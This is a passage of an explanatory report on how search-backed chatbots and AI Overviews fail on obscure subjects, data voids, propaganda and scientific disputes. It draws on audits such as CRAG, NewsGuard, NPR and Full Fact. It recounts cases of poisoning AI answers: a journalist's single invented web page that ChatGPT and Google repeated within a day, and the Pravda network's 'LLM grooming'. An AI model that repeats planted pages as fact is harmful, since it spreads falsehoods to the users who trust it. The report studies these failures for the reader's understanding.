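The system first turns the request into one or more search queries. If the user wrote only "the Colorado River", or the system drops "Argentina" from the query, nearly all the results will be about the American river. The best pages may be in Spanish, under "Río Colorado", and an English query could miss them.

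A search engine then looks for matching pages. The older method, keyword search, ranks pages by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to unusual words. A newer method, dense retrieval, uses a model to convert the query and each page into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and returns the pages whose numbers are closest to the query's. It can therefore find a page that uses different words from the query. But that model also learned from text in which some subjects were far more common than others, so the search tool can have trouble with obscure subjects, separate from any trouble the chatbot has. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites a test on simple questions about people, places and things, in which dense retrieval did much worse than keyword search and worked mainly for subjects that were common in its training.

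Sometimes the search results do not contain the answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *CRAG*, saved up to 50 web pages for each of 4,409 questions. They estimated that the pages contained the answer for 93% of the questions that people had written with the help of a web search, but for only 74% of those built from a database that included obscure subjects. The first figure is high partly because people had used search results to find the answers. The researchers also observed that searches usually found less about moderately popular and obscure subjects than about popular ones.

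Next, the system selects which text to pass to the model. In the same test, the top 5 pages contained the answer to about 69% of the questions, and the full set of 50 contained it for 85%. For more than 30% of the questions, the search had found the answer but the system left it out because the model couldn't accept enough text. Current models accept much longer inputs, so this should now happen less often. But as the documents get longer, models invent more answers about topics the documents don't cover.

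For a rare subject, the selection may contain one useful page and several irrelevant ones. The useful page may also be incomplete. Many research papers are behind paywalls, so a chatbot may read only the abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that a model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section, where researchers tend to be more cautious. The study used only one model and a few journals, but it suggests that a search could add to the overstatement that Peters and Chin-Yee found.

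The model then writes the answer from the selected text. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo became more willing to answer at this point, whether or not it had found the right information.

| GPT-4 Turbo | From memory | With search and a database |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 34% | 44% |
| Wrong | 14% | 30% |
| Did not answer | 53% | 26% |

When the AI was given sources, the share of questions it left unanswered fell by 27 percentage points. Correct answers rose by 10 points and wrong answers by 17. The researchers attribute the extra errors to irrelevant search results.

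Finally, the system attaches links to the answer. A link can point to a page that does not support the sentence beside it, but shared names cause an error that is harder to notice. If a chatbot gives the American Colorado River's length in an account of the Argentine one, the linked page will show the same figure, and the claim will count as fully supported under the definition used for grounding. A reader would catch the error only by checking which river the page describes.

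Yang and colleagues built this problem into their test by filling the database with subjects that had similar names, such as "phantom" and "phantom of the opera". Even a perfect search cannot help if no reliable page exists, or if the only pages were planted to mislead.

### Does search close the popularity gap?

CRAG is unusual in sorting search-based results by popularity. Its score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a system that never answered would score zero. The figures in the second row are calculated from GPT-4 Turbo's reported scores when it answered from memory and the reported changes after search and the database were added.

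| GPT-4 Turbo's score | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 21 | 11 | 8 |
| With search and a database | 17 | 18 | 14 |

The gap between popular and obscure subjects fell from 13 points to 3, which supports the idea that outside sources help most where a model's memory is weakest. But the gap narrowed partly because answers about popular subjects got worse, and even the best score in the table is low. The test also had only about 200 questions in each popularity group, so a gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

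The database probably made the results for obscure subjects look better than ordinary web search would have, because it included the data the researchers had used to write these questions. A person who asks a chatbot about an obscure river can't be sure that an entry on it exists.

Yang and colleagues also tested five commercial products of the time, including Copilot Pro, ChatGPT Plus and Perplexity. These did much better overall but still answered 16% to 25% of the questions incorrectly, and torso and tail subjects were among their weak points.

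A newer test found a large gap in accuracy between popular and obscure subjects, even with retrieval. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about pictures by looking up information in Wikipedia and Wikidata. Its accuracy was 74% for subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month and 41% for those with fewer than 100. A rival system scored 71% and 40%.

The researchers attribute the gap to missing material, because two different systems showed nearly the same decline. Their review of 1,200 errors only partly supports this. The subject was missing from the collection in 26% of them. In another 12%, the system failed to find information that was there, and in 8% it found the right information and still answered wrongly. Rare subjects may also be harder to recognise in a picture, which would not affect a typed question. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026),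 which uses text alone, also reports that two earlier retrieval systems became much less accurate on rare facts.

An AI that finds the right sources may still summarise a subject badly if none of them gives an overview. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* tested whether models could predict an update to treatment guidelines for peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a rare group of blood cancers, before it was published. The trial results were already public, and the models could probably find them by searching. They extracted data from individual trials well but predicted only 37% to 40% of the update correctly. This score understates how well they would do at an ordinary summary, because predicting what a committee will recommend is harder than summarising what is known. Still, the gap between the two results suggests that combining scattered studies is harder for models than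 reading a single one.

No published test seems to have measured how a subject's popularity affects the accuracy of a current chatbot with web search. The two largest recent studies examine Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, and neither sorts its results by popularity.

### Why two audits of AI Overviews disagree

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches into Google in March and April 2026. Google showed an AI overview for 7,583 of them. The researchers used a model to divide the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with all the pages its overview cited.

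They found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support. For 4.1% of claims, the cited pages contradicted the claim or disagreed with each other about it, and for 7.0%, the pages did not address it. One overview stated that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but according to the sources, it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

The true rate may be lower than 11.0%, because the researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some pages, such as weather forecasts, had also changed before the researchers saved them.

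These figures provide little evidence about obscure subjects. Trending searches are ones that many people are making, and two thirds of the trending searches in the study were about sports or entertainment. *LMEnt* counts 99.7% of the subjects in Wikipedia as torso or tail. Xu and colleagues warn that their sample may not represent rarer searches.

The second audit, of medical questions, had a much worse result. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and obtained 3,474 usable overviews. They divided these into 24,060 statements, about half of which had a checkable citation. They used a small model called HallOumi to assess those with a checkable citation, and it classified 47.1% of them as supported by the cited pages.

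HallOumi was stricter than people. In a sample of 100 statements, it rejected 23.9% of those that human checkers considered supported and accepted 9.1% of those that they considered unsupported. The researchers used these error rates to correct the result:

(47.1 − 9.1) / (100 − 23.9 − 9.1) = 56.7%.

The correction is based on only 100 statements, so the plausible range is wide, from 45% to 69%. Even 69% is far below the 89% that Xu and colleagues found. The difference probably has several causes.

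One difference between the studies is the rule for what counts as support. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that the overview cited, and half of the overviews cited at least eight. Agnoli and colleagues accepted it only from the pages cited for that statement. Suppose an overview makes ten claims. Nine appear somewhere in the cited pages, but only six appear on the page linked beside them. The overview would score 90% under the first rule and 60% under the second. The stricter rule is closer to what happens when a reader clicks one link to check one sentence.

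The questions also differed. Three quarters of the trending searches had three words or fewer, while the typical medical question had about 31 words and often described a patient's situation. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that this made the medical questions harder to answer with good support, but the effect appears modest in their own results. The uncorrected rate was 52% for the least complex questions and 46% for the most complex, and keeping only the short, single questions raised it only to 50%.

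Medicine doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Health had the highest support rate of any category in the spring audit, at 94.8%, although that figure comes from just 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues also mention an earlier test by Oumi, the company behind HallOumi, which used the same checker and found 67% of statements supported. This suggests that the checker and the choice of questions each explain part of the gap, but the tests differ in too many ways to say how much. Google may also have changed its system between April and September.

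Neither audit found that good citations were a reliable sign of a good answer. Xu and colleagues report that the credibility of the cited sites was largely unrelated to whether their pages supported the claims, so a citation to a familiar site does not show that the page supports the claim.

Agnoli and colleagues compared grounding with medical quality, using lists of points that doctors had written for each question. The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. For 2,065 questions, the doctors had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the overviews made at least one such claim. There was almost no correlation (0.01) between grounding and the combined score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews without citations scored 40%, and those with citations scored 39%.

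One possible explanation is that Google's model writes much of the answer from memory and the system then adds links to pages that seem to fit. If so, its answers about rare disorders would have the weaknesses of a summary from memory, despite the links. The pages may also be out of date or incomplete, so an overview could follow them closely and still miss what doctors wanted. Finally, measurement error may have hidden a real relationship, because each overview's grounding score was based on only about four statements and an imperfect checker.

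## What happens when almost nothing reliable has been written?

A chatbot that searches for an obscure subject may find only a page or two and repeat them even if they are wrong. In February 2026 a journalist published one invented article, and within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI were presenting it as fact. Chatbots did better against state propaganda in a July 2026 test, debunking false stories about three quarters of the time, but fact-checkers had already investigated every story. Publishing a correction fixes some wrong answers but not all.

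### Data voids

*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes search terms for which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Michael Golebiewski worked on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and danah boyd was a researcher at Microsoft and the institute Data & Society. One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but most of the first page came from weather, property and directory sites that automatically generate a page for every town in the country.

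Most data voids can be harmless, according to Golebiewski and boyd, but they are often hard to detect. A void can also exist for a phrase rather than a whole subject. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015, wrote that a Google search had set him on the path to white supremacy. There was plenty of reliable material on crime in the United States, but almost nobody outside white supremacist groups used the phrase Roof typed, so the search led him to one of their websites.

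Breaking news can also expose a lack of reliable information. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, a small community in Texas, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Little reliable reporting existed in the first hours, and people on Twitter and Reddit tried to link the attack to Antifa, a left-wing movement. Newsweek ran a headline that attributed this claim to far-right media, but search pages cut off the attribution, so anyone who read only the search page saw a statement that Antifa was responsible.

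In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that search engines at the time never told users there was too little information, because their designers had built them to return something. A ranking also only compares the pages available. The top result for the Yangtze ranks above thousands of other pages, but one for Harrold-Oklaunion may rank above only a few dozen poor ones. A chatbot with a search tool has the same weakness because it writes from whichever pages the search returns.

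If a subject had a thousand accurate pages and ten false ones, a search that picked five pages at random would have a 95% chance of returning only accurate ones. With only two accurate pages and the same ten false ones, 83% of the pages would be false, and about a third of the time all five results would be false. Real search engines don't pick at random, but they can't return accurate pages that don't exist. An answer copied from a false page is still grounded in its source, so a reader who follows the link will find the claim there.

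### One invented web page

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested this in February 2026 after a tip that AI answers were easy to manipulate. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he described publishing an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. The others on the list were real reporters who had agreed to take part and people he had made up. As evidence, he cited a South Dakota contest that does not exist.

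Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating Germain's ranking as fact. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, both the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews reproduced his text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, or at least did not pick it up as quickly. Google's search trend data showed no interest in the subject, so his page had little or no competition.

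This case shows that a single page on a little-visited website can determine the answers of two very widely used products. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Germain chose a harmless subject about which almost nothing had been written, and a reporter whose invented page had no effect might never have written about it. The case is even weaker evidence about Claude, which may have treated the page as unreliable or may not have found it.

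The result was not a complete fluke, though. Germain had also invented some traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping, and when the interviewer searched for them on Google, the AI Overview described two of them, with their names and cities.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take Germain's title by publishing an article that named her the winner of a later contest, but the AI she asked still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because the BBC and several blogs had by then repeated his story, even though the BBC article explained that it was false. If he is right, the subject was no longer one that almost nobody had written about, and an article debunking the claim had helped keep it in the AI's answers.

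Gizmodo tried the question later. According to Google's overview, no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT produced a hypothetical ranking of four of the best-known technology journalists in the United States. Models' moderate preference for famous names, described earlier, may be stronger when they have no other information.

Germain also found AI answers on health and money that relied on companies' own publicity. One repeated a cannabis company's false claim that its gummies had no side effects. Answers about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey came from press releases promoting the clinics. Even a well-covered subject like hair transplants can contain a data void, because there may be little independent writing on which clinic is best, while every clinic has a reason to publish something.

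By June 2026 Google had extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in search. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper on why such a policy is hard to enforce at the source.

### The dispute over Russian propaganda

The Moscow-based Pravda network consists of about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The report accused the network of publishing false claims to influence chatbots instead of human readers, a tactic now known as "LLM grooming".

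NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims spread by a Russian fake news network. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots accepted the claim in 33.5% of answers and identified it as disinformation in 48.2%. The other 18.2% were inconclusive.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, reports a very different result. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, asking each one every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited the Pravda network.

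Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's report. Another five closely followed very specific stories on Pravda sites that were too obscure for anyone to have debunked, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The last three were about broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked. The researchers asked each question 32 times, and the rates below are calculated from their counts.

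| Source of the questions | Answers | Answers citing the Pravda network |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network when they can't find anything better. They found little evidence of successful grooming and consider data voids the main problem.

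#### Why did one test find 33% and the other 5%?

The choice of questions explains part of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard used obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safety filters, and the widely debunked claims they tested themselves were probably easier. But even if all 21 false answers had been among the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions, the false-answer rate for those questions would have been only 13%.

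The two teams also classified answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. NewsGuard's published figures have a separate category for answers that identified disinformation, so this can't have happened every time. The accusation is hard to check further because NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its coding rules.

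Alyukov and colleagues sorted answers into only two categories, "supporting" and "not supporting", so an answer that presented a false claim as one side of "conflicting reports" could pass. About ten of the answers that cited the network did this. Counting them all as failures would raise the overall failure rate from 5% to about 7%, which still leaves most of the difference unexplained.

Some of the rest may come from timing and the choice of products. The April test took place after NewsGuard's report attracted wide attention, so developers may already have made changes. NewsGuard also tested ten chatbots instead of four, and its results vary greatly between products. The Decoder reports that in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, the share of answers repeating false claims ranged from 10% for Claude to about 57% for Inflection's chatbot.

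#### Grooming or data voids?

The pattern in the table could appear with or without deliberate grooming. Alyukov and colleagues reason that if grooming had worked, chatbots would have cited the network in answers to all kinds of questions. That does not follow, because even a deliberate campaign would be most visible where it had the least competition. In the example, ten false pages made little difference to a subject with a thousand accurate ones but took over a subject with only two. The researchers also argue against deliberate targeting of voids on the separate ground that the network mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

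Their explanation also accounts for the citations better than it does the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, supporting false claims in 13.5% of its answers in each city. But nearly all the citations to the network came from Copilot, and only four answers used such a link to support a false claim. Most of the false answers must therefore have come from something else, such as a different website, the model's training data or a tendency to accept the question's premise.

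Alyukov and colleagues say they can't rule out hallucination but consider it unlikely, because they saw no invented links and several chatbots supported the same false claims. They call the study preliminary and note that it covered few claims and models. The 416 answers are also less informative than 416 independent answers would be, since they came from only 13 questions and most of the chatbots gave nearly the same answer each time. Citation rates also differed widely between products around the 8% average. If Copilot produced almost all of the 34 citations, it cited the network in nearly a third of its 104 answers.

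The two sides' headline figures differ more than their views do. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) presents the view of NewsGuard, where Sadeghi is an editor. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, which had been covered worldwide, every chatbot except China's DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. The chatbots did worse on stories with little coverage. After a Russian strike in January 2025, Russian state media reported the death of Jepp Hansen, supposedly a Danish pilot who had been training Ukrainian forces. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor, but several chatbots repeated the story.

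Reliable sources can also be scarce in a particular language. Sadeghi describes tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, which have fewer such sources. Alyukov and colleagues asked all their questions in English, so their 5% figure may be too low for people who use smaller languages.

The disagreement matters most for the remedy, because blocking one network's sites would solve the problem only if that network were the cause. Sadeghi reports that some chatbots stopped citing Pravda sites in May 2025 but still repeated Russian falsehoods and cited other propaganda sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes how Pravda content could reach models despite a block, since Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as sources and developers commonly train models on Wikipedia.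 Neither test shows whether the network has affected what models learn in training, because a chatbot that can search may have found the false claim on the web.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the question because it sells AI developers a service that supplies corrections to false claims. Its results may still be right, but this interest is another reason to want NewsGuard to publish its questions and coding rules.

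### Fewer refusals and more false answers

NewsGuard regularly repeats its tests with new false claims. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the results from August 2024 and August 2025. Chatbots widely adopted web search between those dates. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| Ten leading chatbots | August 2024 | August 2025 |
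|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

False and correct answers both increased because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. The share of their answers that were false rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller change than the title suggests. Search had a similar effect on GPT-4 Turbo in the 2024 test described earlier.

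Comparing two months is risky, however, because the result depends on which claims were spreading. NewsGuard's "fail rate", which combines false answers and refusals, was 40% in June 2025. It was 25% in July, according to *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The chatbots can't have improved that much in a month. NewsGuard (2025) attributes the poor June result partly to breaking news, on which reliable reporting was scarce or arrived after the false claims. In January 2026, chatbots repeated false claims in more than 28% of answers, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

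The fail rate also counts refusals the same as false answers. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that Chinese chatbots failed on 53% of questions about pro-China falsehoods and Western ones on 24%. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. Declining is a poor response when good evidence is available and a government would rather people didn't see it, but it may be the best response when a chatbot has found only one anonymous web page.

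### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

Percentages like these aren't enough to decide whether to avoid chatbots, because the usual alternative is a search engine that relies on the same web. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a comparison by the American public broadcaster and NewsGuard in July 2026. It used 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025. The testers wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one, such as "did this happen?", and one that assumed the story was true, such as "why did this happen?"

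NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the false story at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots met this standard about three quarters of the time. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots pointed out that the premise was false.

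NPR compared how often each kind of tool failed to challenge a false story at all. Search links failed more often than chatbots but less often than the AI summaries at the top of search results. Overall, the summaries still debunked most of the stories. Google's usually did, Bing's usually failed, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for all but three of the questions and Bing for fewer than half, so their summaries did not cover the same questions.

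The rules favoured ordinary search. A page of search results passed if even one relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood uncritically, though a real person might click on one that did. The chatbots still did better, even though their answers cited state-linked media about as often as search results did, so their advantage probably came from how they used the pages. When asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, had also seen chatbots find a correction that existed only in Turkish.

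Some of the remaining answers included the right warning but gave it too late. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end. NPR did not count such answers as debunks.

Google objected that many of the "failed" answers offered useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. The second objection is fair if someone takes the results as the error rate for everyday questions. Alyukov and colleagues similarly argue that most users are unlikely to meet this kind of disinformation, because they would have to ask a very specific question on a poorly covered subject. But the answer is no more accurate for the person who does ask. And although data voids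 mostly involve rare searches, a rare search can quickly become common, as searches for Sutherland Springs did within hours.

A different limitation probably made the chatbots look better. NewsGuard had a fact check for each of the 15 stories, so someone had already investigated every one. Any test of this kind has the same problem, since researchers can't mark an answer as false until someone has established the truth. Chatbots may do worse on falsehoods that no one has noticed.

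More direct evidence on data voids comes from a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich. According to NPR, the paper found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. This supports the idea that the balance of available pages affects the answer, although NPR does not report how large the effect was. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once those articles are in the training data.

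### Does filling the void repair the answer?

Golebiewski and boyd argued in 2018 that removing bad pages would not be enough, because new ones could easily replace them, so somebody also has to write good ones. After the Charleston murders, journalists wrote about the phrase that Roof had searched for, which gave search engines more varied material. White nationalists then moved to a new phrase.

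Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, examined whether corrections reach chatbots. Its staff asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, before and after publishing their own fact checks. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Some chatbots gave the right answer a few days later, often citing Full Fact's article, but several kept giving the wrong one.

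The answer may also have changed between the two dates because other outlets published corrections, the company updated its model, or the chatbot's answers vary by chance. In Alyukov and colleagues' audit, Gemini's verdict on a false claim differed in 17% of comparisons between answers to the same question on the same day. The citations make chance less likely, since a chatbot that corrects itself and links to Full Fact's article has probably used it.

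The chatbots that stayed wrong are harder to explain. A correction helps only if the search finds it, the system passes it to the model, and the model gives it more weight than the false pages. Any of these steps can fail. A correction in one language may not help someone who asks in another. The 39 errors can't be compared with NewsGuard's percentages because they are a count, not an error rate.

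Companies can also repair individual answers. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Google told NPR it had already updated some of its answers. These repairs help people who later ask the same questions, but the system remains just as likely to be wrong about a new false story.

All these repairs depend on somebody noticing the error. Fact-checkers concentrate on claims that are spreading, and companies respond to journalists. If an automatically generated page gives the wrong length for the Pequonnock River, probably nobody will publish a correction, and a chatbot could repeat the figure for years.

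## What happens when there is plenty of material but the sources disagree?

An AI summary of a dispute can get its facts right and still misrepresent where the dispute stands. Physicists who graded six AI systems on an unsolved problem in superconductivity found that the systems often acknowledged competing views, but also mixed speculation with accepted findings and sometimes presented outdated views as current. In a 2025 audit of AI search tools and research assistants, most answers to debate questions gave only one side. Asking for both sides can fix that, but it can also make a settled question look open.

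Unlike scarcity, disagreement doesn't necessarily go away when people write more. Physicists have written about high-temperature superconductivity for forty years and still disagree about its cause, so a search will find plenty of good papers that contradict one another.

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance. In ordinary superconductors such as lead, this happens because vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. That theory can't explain the cuprates, a group of copper-based ceramics discovered in 1986, some of which superconduct at up to about −140 °C. Electrons pair up in cuprates too, but physicists don't agree on what binds them.

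A good summary of this dispute would name the main explanations, such as the idea that magnetic fluctuations bind the electrons, and give fringe ones less space. It would describe the experiments for and against each explanation and how much weight they deserve, and separate what physicists have settled from what they haven't.

### Specialists grade six systems

*Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) uses 67 questions that 12 specialists in cuprates wrote to test deep knowledge of the field. Some questions have an agreed numerical answer. Others concern unresolved disputes, such as the evidence for a "quantum critical point", a transition at absolute zero that might explain some of the cuprates' strange behaviour.

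ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 searched the web. The other two systems, Google's NotebookLM and a custom system that the researchers built, answered from a library of 1,726 experimental papers. The researchers assembled the library by collecting the papers cited in 15 review articles that the specialists recommended, adding 28 recent papers and removing the theoretical ones.

Nine of the specialists graded the written answers without knowing which system had produced them. They gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each of balance, completeness, brevity and use of evidence. A balanced answer had to include several perspectives where the field disagreed. NotebookLM had the highest average scores for balance, completeness and evidence. The table compares NotebookLM with each of the other systems. Each figure is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one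 observed if the two systems were equally good.

| Compared with NotebookLM | Balance | Completeness | Brevity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Perplexity | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| Claude 3.5 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.011 | under 0.001 |
| Gemini 1.5 | under 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.24 | 0.012 |
| Custom system | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.25 | under 0.001 |

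NotebookLM's lead on balance is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and its lead on completeness and evidence is fairly unlikely to be. The result for brevity is less clear because two accounts of the study conflict. Guo and colleagues report a slight advantage for NotebookLM, but Venugopalan and Kim, who both worked on the study, call it the least succinct of the six (*Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, 2026).

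The custom system did much worse with the same library. It scored higher than Perplexity and Claude for balance, but its completeness scores did not differ significantly from those of any web system. It appears to have scored lower than ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini for evidence, because NotebookLM's lead over it was far clearer than NotebookLM's lead over those three. The researchers attribute the custom system's weaker results to its simple method of finding text. Their conclusion that the two library systems outperformed the web systems therefore rests mostly on NotebookLM's results.

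The curated library kept out weak sources, whereas the web systems often cited popular articles, unreviewed preprints and theoretical papers that speculated about what an experiment meant. The library also contained more of the relevant research. The researchers obtained 961 of its 1,726 papers from publishers, and only the other 765 were openly available to the web systems.

But the two groups of systems also had different instructions. The researchers told NotebookLM to summarise the "major different perspectives" and to prefer experimental results, and they told the custom system to provide different points of view. They describe no such instructions for the web systems. Some of NotebookLM's lead in balance may therefore come from being told to cover different perspectives, which a reader could ask any chatbot to do. NotebookLM also put each perspective under its own heading, so the graders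 may have been able to recognise its answers even without names.

### What the specialists complained about

The specialists found the answers surprisingly competent, especially on questions with a definite answer. When they asked at what composition a particular change occurs in one cuprate, all six systems gave a satisfactory figure.

The systems had more trouble connecting evidence from different experiments. The specialists listed ten kinds of evidence that belonged in an answer about the quantum critical point, and even the best answers covered only a few. The systems missed important papers in the library because those papers never used the words "quantum critical point". A specialist would know that a measurement of heat capacity is relevant, but a system that matches a question's wording to that of papers can overlook it.

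The systems also failed to distinguish current findings from those they had replaced. The specialists asked about the symmetry of the electron pairs, which can be "s-wave" (roughly the same in all directions) or "d-wave" (varying with direction). NotebookLM correctly identified d-wave as the dominant view, but it also gave s-wave pairing its own heading and cited early evidence for it in one group of cuprates, although later papers in the library had overturned that view. The same answer contained a false statement about neutron scattering and cited two papers unrelated to cuprates.

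According to Guo and colleagues, the systems also presented speculation as accepted science, in an authoritative tone that could mislead someone outside the field. They couldn't read graphs properly, so they relied on what a paper's authors wrote about the results. This matters in a dispute because rival groups often interpret the same graph differently.

The researchers collected the answers in December 2024, and developers have since replaced all of those models. Before the paper came out in November 2025, some of the specialists noticed that newer models wrote better and reasoned better about text. The grading took so much expert time that the researchers don't expect to repeat it for each new model. The study is therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it goes wrong now.

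### Measuring what a whole field believes

A model can process an entire literature that is too large for a person to read. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) used this capacity in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, an MIT-led study, to estimate how much support each explanation of superconductivity has. They found 179,538 publications from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year, about 18,000 papers. With specialists' help, they defined nine mechanisms that might bind the electrons.

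GPT-5 mini then scored each paper from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive) on every mechanism, guided by about 25 examples that specialists had labelled. Only 5,446 papers, or 30%, scored above zero on any mechanism. The most common mechanisms were antiferromagnetic fluctuations, crystal vibrations, and strong repulsion and other interactions among electrons.

The results varied by material, as they should. Crystal vibrations are the standard explanation for ordinary superconductors, while support for magnetic explanations rose quickly after the discovery of cuprates. A single total for all superconductors would have hidden this difference, because some materials have far more papers than others.

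To test whether the scores were stable, the researchers took 50 random papers and changed one thing at a time. They reworded the instructions, paraphrased the abstracts, varied the temperature setting that controls randomness, and replaced GPT-5 mini with four other models. The ranking of the mechanisms stayed much the same. Changing the model made the most difference.

These tests are weaker than they sound. If the 50 papers were typical, only about 15 of them would have had any non-zero scores, with about 27 such scores in total. That is too few to tell whether the scores for rarely supported mechanisms are stable. All five models also came from OpenAI, so they could all make the same misreading, and none of the tests would detect it.

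Even perfectly stable and accurate scores would measure only what physicists have written. A model given the medical literature of 1970 could have correctly and consistently reported that most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, but researchers later traced most ulcers to a bacterium or to common painkillers. Cheng and colleagues likewise say that their method can't decide between competing mechanisms and that agreement was hard to reach "even among our own authors".

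### Why counting papers can mislead

Papers that rely on the same experiment, like web pages that copy one another, provide less evidence than the same number of independent sources. In a made-up example, 17 papers address a dispute between two mechanisms.

| | Mechanism A | Mechanism B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in favour | 12 | 5 |
| Papers that rely on one shared experiment | 10 | 0 |
| Separate experiments in favour | 3 | 5 |

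71% of the papers support A. But ten of those papers reanalyse or build on the same experiment, so A is supported by only three separate experiments, compared with five for B. If someone finds a fault in the shared experiment, A will be left with two.

Counting papers instead of experiments can reverse the conclusion. Suppose exactly one of the two mechanisms is right, both seemed equally likely at the start, and each experiment has an 80% chance of favouring the right one. Each experiment then multiplies the odds of the mechanism it favours by four. If we treat all 17 papers as separate experiments, A leads by seven and the odds in its favour are 4⁷, or about 16,000 to 1. If we count only the eight actual experiments, B leads by two and the odds in favour of B are 4², or 16 to 1.

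Even if a model scored every one of these papers correctly, and gave the same scores however the wording changed, the total would still favour A. A chatbot that searches the web has the same problem, because most of the papers it finds will favour A.

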